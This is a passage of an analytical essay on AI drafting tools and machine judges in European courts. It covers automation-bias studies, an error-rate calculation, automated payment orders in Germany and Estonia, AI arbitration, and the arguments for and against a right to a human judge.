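Anchoring is most relevant when an AI draft contains a figure, such as an amount of damages or the length of a prison sentence. The persuasive effect of the text matters more to whether a draft can lead a judge to the wrong legal question, which is what the Norwegian Bar Association fears. On persuasion, CEPEJ relies on an experiment by Salvi and co-authors (2025), in which 900 people in the United States debated a social or political question with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81%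 higher than in a debate with a human. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no significant advantage.

A drafting tool does not debate with the judge, and she can check its text against the case file. But some tools may be tailored to the judges who use them. Lower Saxony's MAKI is meant to base its proposals on earlier rulings of the same panel. That should make its drafts more consistent with the panel's case law, but it may also make them harder for the panel to resist, because they would resemble the panel's own reasoning.

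### When judges reject the advice

Research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, points the other way. American judges consult these scores when deciding on bail or sentences. Imai and co-authors (2023) ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of such a score with judges, covering 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors as judges without it, both in releasing people who reoffended and in being strict with people who would not have reoffended.

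The score may have influenced judges even though the error rates did not change, because it could have improved some decisions and worsened others. The 70% agreement does not show influence, because a judge who never looked at the score would also agree with it in many cases. The trial makes it unlikely that judges in that county simply followed the score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where an algorithm recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges often departed from its recommendations, which influenced them less over the years. If automation bias grew with familiarity, one would expect the recommendations to influence them more. However, judges were more lenient than the algorithm towards married and employed defendants and harsher towards black defendants, which suggests that some used their freedom in a discriminatory way.

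Whether overriding the advice improves the decision depends on the judge. Angelova and co-authors (2025) found that some of the 62 judges in their sample did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to detain people with an address in another state, although this was a poor predictor of how they would behave on release.

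Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such studies that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that there is no sign of over-reliance. This should be much more reassuring about risk scores than about AI drafts. A draft saves the judge the work of writing, a saving she loses if she disagrees, whereas a score saves her hardly any work and gives her one more thing to consider. An American bail decision is also a quick prediction, while a European judge in a contested civil claim has to establish past events and give reasons.

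*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how the design of a trial may affect a judge's response to a score. A judge who sees scores in only some of her cases might carry habits between the cases with scores and those without. A court that showed judges a draft in every case could therefore see more deference than a trial had predicted.

### Counting the errors that remain

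The two failures, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, can be combined in a simple calculation. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the judge catches, and *w* the share of correct suggestions that she wrongly overturns. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose that software drafts judgments in 1,000 payment claims and gets 100 of them wrong. The judges catch 40 of these and sign the other 60. They also overturn 2% of the 900 correct drafts, which adds 18 errors. The court ends up with 78 wrong judgments, or 7.8%. The table shows what happens if the judges catch more or fewer errors.

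| Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts signed | Correct drafts wrongly overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 18 | 11.8% |
| 18% | 82 | 18 | 10.0% |
| 40% | 60 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 3.8% |

If the judges catch fewer than 18% of the errors, reviewing the drafts produces worse results than signing them all unread. Whether the software helps also depends on how often the judges would err without it. If that rate is 8%, they must catch more than 38% of the software's errors for the court to benefit. If it is 5%, they must catch more than 68%. If it is 12%, the software reduces errors slightly even if the judges catch none of its mistakes.

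The formula assumes that a judge who overturns a wrong draft then gets the case right. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although most people would rather see a debt collector resubmit a valid claim than a debtor pay too much.

The final error rate does not show how far the judges relied on the drafts. A second court whose judges caught 85% of the wrong drafts but overturned 7% of the correct ones would also end up with 78 wrong judgments, though its judges would depart from the draft in 148 cases, compared with 58 in the first court. The results of Worledge and colleagues do not show the degree of reliance either. For the date of the last payment, the assistant was wrong in 14% of cases and the students who used it in 12%. The students could have caught 14% of its errors and overturned nothing correct, or caught 45% and overturned 5% of its correct recommendations. To measure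 practical influence, researchers have to publish *c* and *w* separately.

A court can also become more accurate while its judges become less independent. If the software improved until it was wrong in only ten of the 1,000 cases, and the judges signed everything, the court would make far fewer errors than before, but the software would in effect decide every claim. A litigant could no longer object that the drafts were unreliable, only that no judge had considered the case. *Judge AI* (2026) tests the separate question of how well a language model does entirely on its own, by giving it cases that human judges had already decided.

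### How well the safeguards are supported

Having the judge reason before seeing the AI output has the most direct experimental evidence of the proposed safeguards, and the results are mixed. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, participants who judged before seeing the wrong advice were 66% accurate, but their accuracy fell to 43% once they had seen it and could revise their answer. That was not significantly better than the 34% accuracy of participants who saw the advice first. In the second experiment, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others handled all three wrong recommendations correctly.

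This is a problem for any procedure in which the judge forms a view and the software then proposes its own result. It is less of a problem for the template that CEPEJ's advisory board once suggested, because the judge never sees a competing proposal. The 66% is the more relevant figure for that procedure. A program that only lists documents the judge's reasons do not mention would also avoid proposing a rival result, though none of these experiments tested such a program.

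The screen design may have contributed to the poor result. To imitate real systems, Agudo and colleagues asked participants to confirm or change the AI's rating rather than their own earlier answer, which made the AI's view the default. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which the most accurate group made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then revised their own. A court that wants a second opinion from software should probably keep the judge's own conclusion on the screen and let it stand unless she actively changes it.

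The Californian trial gives some support for links to the file, since students saved the most time on tasks that required searching many pages. The researchers designed the links for checking but did not test the same assistant without them, so the links' contribution is unknown. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that how a tool directs the reader to the documents matters. In its experiment, 206 law students received legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or neither. Highlighting made the students faster, while summaries brought no measurable benefit. Highlighting also keeps the original text in front of the reader, so a judge has at least a chance to notice an email that the software did not mark.

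In a trial in Pakistan, the specific training led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising texts and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk. It also led them to use AI far more overall. If a trained judge is half as likely to accept a given error but consults AI eight times as often, she may accept more errors in total, though the trial did not measure that total.

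Article 14 of the AI Act requires only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a system's design and the organisation that uses it also cause over-reliance. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least allow the requirements to change as the evidence improves.

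There is hardly any evidence on the right to opt out. The trial with Pakistani judges shows that people with a real choice may leave a tool unused, but it did not compare the decisions of judges who declined the tool with those of judges who were not allowed to decline. The judges who decline AI drafts are likely to be those who distrust them and would have checked them carefully anyway, while judges who trust the software too much will leave it on. An opt-out therefore protects judges' independence from their court presidents better than it protects litigants from judges' automation bias.

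Without logs, Mehmood and colleagues could not have found that a fifth of the prompts delegated substantive work. But they did not compare judges whose use they logged with judges whose use they did not, so the trial cannot show whether logging makes judges more careful. Logging might also drive some judges to private chatbots.

These studies also do not directly test the rule that judges need not justify a departure. The closest evidence comes from Catalonia, where prison officials use the RisCanvi system to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, the officials disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases. An official who changes the system's estimate needs a second person to validate the change. This step may discourage disagreement, as a duty to give reasons would, but officials might also agree so often because they find the estimates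 convincing or have little time.

Accountability can reduce deference to automated advice. In a laboratory study of simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people relied less on faulty automated advice when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A judge's ordinary duty to give reasons is closer to this kind of accountability than a duty to explain only departures from the draft, because the ordinary duty applies whether or not she agrees with the draft.

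On accuracy alone, however, the case for free departure weakens as the software improves. If judges catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct drafts, their departures do more good than harm only when the software is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. Below that rate, discouraging departures would reduce the number of wrong judgments, so a ministry with a very accurate system could argue for a comment box on statistical grounds. CEPEJ would then have to defend its ban on compulsory justification on the ground of judicial independence, which does not depend on how often the judge is right.

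## Proposals to let a machine decide

If judges who correct a very accurate system add more errors than they remove, a government may question whether it needs the judges. CEPEJ's ban on total automation rules out replacing them, and CEPEJ knows of no European court that has done so. But computers already issue orders in uncontested cases, and some lawyers would let them do much more.

### Estonia's robot judge

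In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The system would analyse the documents and reach a decision, which a human judge could revise, according to the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* gave a limit of €7,000 and described the human judge as available on appeal. These safeguards differ because a judge who can revise decisions might look at all of them, whereas an appeal judge sees only those that someone appeals.

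Later retellings went further. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* said Estonia's Ministry of Justice had already "developed and piloted" the software. The ministry eventually called the *Wired* article misleading. Its *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) said Estonia had never had such a project "or even an ambition" to start one.

The ministry did have a more modest plan, which may explain some of the confusion. It wanted to automate payment orders, a quick procedure for undisputed debts. According to the EBRD, a development bank that assesses court systems, about half of Estonia's civil cases go through this procedure, and a single department at the Haapsalu courthouse handles them all in fully digital form. In 2022 court officials still ran the procedure, but the ministry thought it could become autonomous.

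Latvia has since gone further, at least in its plans. In *Urgent*, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) wrote to the Estonian ministry with questions from colleagues at Latvia's justice ministry who were planning payment orders that no judge "or any other person" would make. They asked whether Estonia's system had ever generated a wrong order and how a debtor could appeal against one.

### Payment orders that no judge reads

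The local court in Stuttgart introduced the present version of Germany's automated payment order procedure on 1 October 1982, and the other German states gradually followed, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). The software follows fixed rules and does not need generative AI. Court officers who are not judges are formally responsible for the procedure, but nobody signs the orders.

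The translation agency could use this procedure against the publisher, since it has no upper limit on the sum claimed. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* page on Germany describes the stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the publisher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The agency enters €2,400 and a brief description of the claim, without evidence | Nothing yet |
| Payment order | The court checks the formalities but not whether the publisher owes the money | Oppose it in writing within two weeks, or later if no enforcement order exists yet |
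| After opposition | The agency cannot enforce the order; an ordinary court hears the case if either side asks | Show a judge the email about the €500 discount |
| Without opposition | The agency applies for an enforcement order, which has the effect of a provisionally enforceable default judgment | Object within two weeks |

An automated court should deal with an application by the next business day, according to Šijanski and Barber's article on the German rules. The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million cases this way and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application. So in about two thirds of its cases, the creditor obtained an enforceable order before any judge had considered the claim. North Rhine-Westphalia alone recorded 1,802,138 payment order cases in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen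 vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026).

Debtors do use their right to a judge. Court statistics for 2025 from the Verkündungsplattform Bayern, Bavaria's official publication site, include a table of concluded civil proceedings, of which 27,147 (24.3%) had begun as payment orders. In 6,556 of these, the creditor already had an enforcement order.

CEPEJ's guidelines concern generative AI, so software that applies fixed rules does not break them. If a court replaced that software with a language model, the payment order would probably still be acceptable, because the publisher can stop it by objecting. The enforcement order is harder to defend, because it has the effect of a judgment and the agency can start to collect before a judge has seen the case. If CEPEJ means its ban on total automation literally, a human would have to approve the enforcement order.

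The German procedure nevertheless helps show what the vague phrase "meaningful access to a human judge" could mean. The publisher receives an objection form with the order and can return it without a lawyer or giving reasons. If the case continues, the judge starts from the parties' arguments rather than the computer's order. A system that charged a high fee for an objection, or required the publisher to show where the machine had gone wrong, would offer much less meaningful access, although a state with either system could say that it guaranteed a human judge.

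Access to a human judge on request does little for people who don't ask for it. A debtor may stay silent because she owes the money, did not understand the letter or was afraid of the costs. EU consumer law protects some of these people even if they do not object. In Banco Español de Crédito (2012), the Court of Justice held that a court dealing with a payment order must be able to examine on its own initiative whether a consumer contract contains unfair terms. Estonian lawyers immediately asked whether the ruling meant the end of their fast procedure, according to an analysis published by Estonia's justice ministry, the Justiits- ja Digiministeerium (2026).

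Estonia responded in 2018 by excluding consumer claims based on excessive default interest or on credit above a statutory cost limit. Software can check both from the numbers on a form, but the form doesn't show whether the lender looked into the borrower's income, which courts also have to check. The courts therefore agreed to stop processing payment orders for consumer credit for the time being, as ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said the procedure was "just creating more debtors".

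A far more capable AI would have had the same problem, because the lenders did not have to submit any evidence. Kalamees and Sein (2020) had already warned in *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* that, without this requirement, sellers could quite easily avoid scrutiny of their standard terms. A state that wants to automate uncontested claims has to decide first what the court must do for a defendant who does not respond, and then whether a machine can do it.

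England has automated a decision that involves slightly more evaluation. If a debtor using its online money claims service admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments. A dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, cites this as a sign that code already makes some first decisions in English courts.

### Agreeing in advance to obey a machine

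Private dispute resolution has moved faster than the courts. The American Arbitration Association and its international branch offer an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents. The system summarises the parties' cases, and the parties confirm that the summaries are correct. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues.

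Meliniotis, who runs a dispute resolution company, asks how English law would apply if the parties left out the human arbitrator. Suppose a builder and a client agree that an AI system will decide any dispute between them. The system orders the client to pay, the client refuses, and the builder asks a court to enforce the result. No English court has answered this question in a reported case. Meliniotis considers three arguments the builder could make and thinks all three would probably fail.

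The system's builder could call its output an arbitration award, but under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal, and software is not a person. A court might uphold the agreement to arbitrate and appoint a human arbitrator instead.

The comparison with expert determination is a better argument for letting a machine decide. Parties often let an accountant or surveyor settle a technical question, and courts rarely interfere with the answer. The expert can even be a firm. Meliniotis replies that in every reported case people did the work, and that judges defer to experts because they trust human skill and accountability.

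The builder's best argument does not depend on these labels. Companies routinely link an interest rate to the Bank of England's base rate and accept whatever the bank announces, so they could also agree to accept whatever the system announces. Meliniotis answers that the bank only supplies a fact, and the contract determines what follows from it, whereas the AI system would decide which side of a dispute is right.

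He would let courts enforce a settlement that the parties reached after reading the AI's opinion, because they would then know what they were accepting. He objects only to a promise to obey an answer that nobody has seen, but every arbitration clause is such a promise. His objection must therefore rest on his account of what an adjudicator is, and his distinction between agreeing before and after the decision adds little to it.

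On that account, adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment. A state may use force to carry out a decision about people's rights only if a person can take responsibility for the decision and answer for it, and if the courts can still supervise the process. Wisdom and empathy make a judge better, but a decision can be legitimate without them. It can also be legitimate without written reasons, which parties to an arbitration may agree to waive.

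Two companies could agree to settle the €2,400 claim by tossing a coin, and that result would have no author either. It seems odd to enforce that agreement but not an agreement to accept the output of a system that at least takes the invoices into account. Meliniotis could answer that an AI award, unlike a coin toss, looks like a finding about who was right. If that is his objection, the parties might avoid it by stating in the contract that the output is only a way of dividing the money.

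Some of his other arguments depend on what AI can do. He writes that an AI system cannot adapt the procedure to a case or recognise when a party has already had a fair chance to speak. A current model can do both, at least in a written procedure, if the parties let it. His argument from responsibility does not have this weakness, because even a perfect decision by an AI would have no human author.

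His conclusion is also much stricter than CEPEJ's guidelines. He would not let an adjudicator use AI to summarise submissions, identify the issues or draft the substance of the reasons. He argues that a judge who gives up those tasks becomes the publisher of the decision instead of its author, and can no longer explain why the law should insist on a human. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of what European courts now want from AI. It is also not obvious that a judge who reads the whole file, and uses a summary to find her way around it, stops being the author of the decision.

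### The case for machines

The simplest argument for a machine judge is that it would reduce delay. A right to a human decision in three years may be worth less to a small business than a machine's decision tomorrow. An article in the Estonian Courts yearbook claims that a software robot can decide hundreds of times faster than a human. But the time saved depends on how many people then ask for a judge. Suppose a court receives 10,000 small claims a year and has enough judges to hear 3,000. If a machine decides them all and 20% go on to a judge, the court can manage. If 40% do, a backlog grows by 1,000 cases a year. A ministry would then be tempted to make it harder to object, which would weaken the access to a human judge that made the machine acceptable.

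A related argument is that automation saves money, and the German experience gives it mixed support. The court in Stuttgart can scan up to 70 barcoded applications a minute, while a clerk needs about seven minutes to type in one paper form. But Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, found in *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026) that the state's central payment order court had far too many staff for such an automated procedure, and that data centre costs per application had almost tripled between 2004 and 2020.

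A machine could also treat like cases alike. Two agencies with identical contracts and emails should not get different results from different judges. Meliniotis answers that one system would repeat its bias in every case, whereas human bias varies from judge to judge and litigants can challenge a judge who has a conflict of interest.

The reply is less decisive than it sounds, because a repeated error is easier to find and correct than a scattered one. A developer can test a system on 1,000 invented claims and fix it for everybody, which nobody can do with 100 judges. Much depends on whether anyone checks for errors. Consistency can also put pressure on judges. In China, courts receive "abnormal judgment warnings" when a ruling deviates from earlier cases, according to *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*. These warnings may lead a judge to give in even when there is good reason to deviate.

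A more ambitious argument for letting a machine decide rests on accuracy. The British author Richard Susskind criticises the "AI fallacy", his term for the belief that a machine has to work like a human in order to outperform one. He remarks that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. The comparison does not fit courts very well. A patient and a surgeon want the same result and can usually tell whether they got it, whereas opposing parties in a lawsuit want opposite results. Because either may lose, both have an interest in how the court decides as well as in the outcome.

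In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test in which expert evaluators would compare opinions by human judges and by an AI without knowing which was which. If the evaluators regularly found the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as the judges', Volokh would in principle accept the AI as a judge, regardless of how it produced its opinions. He thinks people also assess human judges by how persuasive their opinions are, since nobody can look inside their heads.

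Persuasiveness is a risky standard for a language model because it can write a fluent defence of either side. The test would be much better if the evaluators had the complete file and plenty of time, and if it included cases chosen for their hidden traps, such as the agency's email.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with judges in *Judge AI*, first circulated in 2025. They used an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Its designers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to sympathy but not to the precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

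A defendant's likeable personality was legally irrelevant, so the machine did better on that point. The precedent is harder to assess because it was weak and a good judge could have had reasons to set it aside. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 was asked which state's law applied to a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges given the same problem did so about half the time.

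These results are impressive for a machine, but they cover a narrow part of a judge's work. The researchers wrote the facts in advance and nobody disputed them, so the model did not have to decide whom to believe or notice a missing document. The judges also knew that no real litigant depended on their answers. The experiments support letting a machine apply a clear rule to agreed facts, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could run a trial.

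### Why a proof is easier to trust than a judgment

Arguments that AI cannot reason have become less convincing. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). One reason CEPEJ gave for human judges in 2025 was that generative AI could not develop causal logic, and it should no longer rely on that reason.

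Mathematicians did not have to take the proof on trust, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checker would have rejected the proof if one step had been wrong, however persuasive the surrounding text was.

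A court has no such checker for most of its work. A program can confirm that €2,400 minus €500 is €1,900, and perhaps that a rule follows from a statute somebody has translated into logic. But it cannot confirm that the agency's email was a binding promise rather than a friendly remark, because that depends on what the two sides reasonably understood. When a witness may be lying, the evidence that would settle this often no longer exists. And when a statute requires "reasonable" notice, people who agree on the facts can still disagree on the answer because they weigh the parties' interests differently.

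A machine may well judge better than most people, including on credibility, but a court could not demonstrate this case by case. It would have to compare the machine's decisions with those of panels of experienced judges, who disagree with one another, and then trust the machine in new cases that might differ from the test cases. Mathematical ability therefore weakens the argument that machines are incapable of judging, but it does not give the losing party a way to check that the judgment in their case was right.

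### What a human judge might add

If the case for a human judge does not depend on skill, it needs another basis, and European lawyers most often mention dignity. They argue that a person whose liberty or family is at stake should be able to address somebody who understands what a prison sentence or the loss of a child means, and should not be treated as an object for a system to process. The argument is powerful in such cases but weaker for an unpaid invoice, and if both the agency and the publisher are companies, neither has human dignity to protect. A three-year wait, or a judge who signs 200 drafts in an afternoon, can also be degrading. Dignity therefore supports a human judge much more in some cases than in others, while CEPEJ's rule covers them all.

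Accountability applies more widely. Meliniotis distinguishes it from liability, since judges generally do not pay damages for their mistakes. A judge who signs a decision still declares that it is hers and has to live with criticism of it. A ministry can answer for general defects in its system, just as a hospital answers for its equipment. It can answer less well for a single judgment, because the minister has not considered the agency's email and has no view on it. A judge who signs without reading has no view on it either, so the argument from accountability supports only a judge who has worked on the case.

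A judge's reasons may also fail to explain her decision. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons dealt with precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's personality, which had influenced their decisions. Meliniotis accepts that human judges can be opaque or rationalise afterwards, but replies that others can still hold them to an ideal they failed to meet, whereas a machine has no relation to that ideal. He is probably right about responsibility, but his reply would be little comfort to the defendant.

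The same experiment also makes empathy look less attractive. Compassion can help a judge see that a tenant who missed a deadline was in hospital, but it can also lead her to favour people she likes. A legislature could instruct a machine to take hardship into account equally for everyone, and the machine might apply that instruction more fairly than many judges. Mercy is different because it consists partly in someone with the power to punish deciding not to. A system that reduces every sentence under certain conditions applies a more lenient rule, which may be better policy but is not mercy.

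Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for an objection to machine judges that would hold however much the technology improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be exposed to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour lives under the law she applies and knows that she could one day be the defendant. A machine will never go to prison or owe anyone money, so it cannot be an equal of the people it judges, even if it decides every case correctly.

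One can object that the exchange of roles is often only theoretical. A judge with a permanent post and a passport will never be an asylum seeker, and an adult judge will never be a child in care. If it is enough that she could have been, the argument depends more on imagination than on real exposure. Supporters of machines might add that the legislators who authorised the system would live under its decisions. That preserves some equality, but at a distance, because the legislators do not know the defendant when they vote. The argument from exchanging roles is strongest for criminal juries, the article's main example, and explains less about why a professional judge should hear a commercial claim.

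The argument from democratic authority concerns who may exercise public power. According to *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, the EU's member governments declared in the Council in 2020 that a human must always make court decisions. In Estonia, the lawyer Karl Joonas Kendla has discussed machine judges as a challenge to the "monopoly of justice", which reserves judicial decisions for human judges, according to Ellex's *Robot Judge* (2025). But government positions and constitutions can change. If a parliament openly voted to give a machine this authority, it would be hard to call the machine's decisions undemocratic merely because a machine made them.

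The argument is stronger when applied to what happens after the vote. When a supplier updates its model, thousands of later cases may be decided differently, although nobody has changed the law. Parliament could require approval of each version, but few members could predict how the new one would treat a promise made by email. Human judges also change the law through their decisions, but they do so one case at a time, in public and often against colleagues who disagree, so others can notice and resist the change. A state could perhaps reproduce some of this by using several independent systems and publishing where their results differ.

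In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examined the justifications for such a right and found that none supported a general one. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for individual treatment, and harm to others. Machines can sometimes match or outperform humans on these points, and human decisions often fall short of the standard their defenders have in mind. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

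In statistics, a prediction is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A court can check this for a system that predicts whether defendants will miss a court date, at least for those it releases. It cannot check this for a contract dispute, because no later event reveals whether the publisher owed €1,900 or €2,400. Huq was writing mainly about predictive tools, and his proposal suits them better than a machine that decides what happened and what the law requires. For ordinary judgments, the right would have to concern the process, which raises the questions about hearing and responsibility again.

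### How fair people find a robot court

Courts also depend on the losing side accepting the result. Drawing on Tom Tyler's research, Meliniotis notes that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the decision-maker listened and took them seriously. He infers that only a human can provide this. Experiments could test whether litigants agree.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people read descriptions of legal proceedings. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing and whether the decision was easy to understand. On average, participants rated the human judge as fairer. But a hearing and an understandable decision raised the AI judge's rating, and in some comparisons participants considered the AI judge no less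 fair than a human one.

Participants preferred a human judge mainly because they expected a more accurate result and a more thorough consideration of the case. They were less concerned about whether the judge would understand the litigant's perspective or let the litigant speak. If that is still true, much of the preference depends on beliefs about ability and could shrink as people see what AI can now do.

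The participants had nothing at stake, however, and they answered before ChatGPT made generative AI familiar. Someone who has just lost a home may care more about who made the decision than someone reading about a stranger's case would. A court could learn more by offering litigants in small claims a choice between a quick machine decision and a human hearing, then asking those who lost whether they would choose the same again. CEPEJ's guidelines would allow such an experiment only if the machine's answer remained a proposal that either side could refuse.
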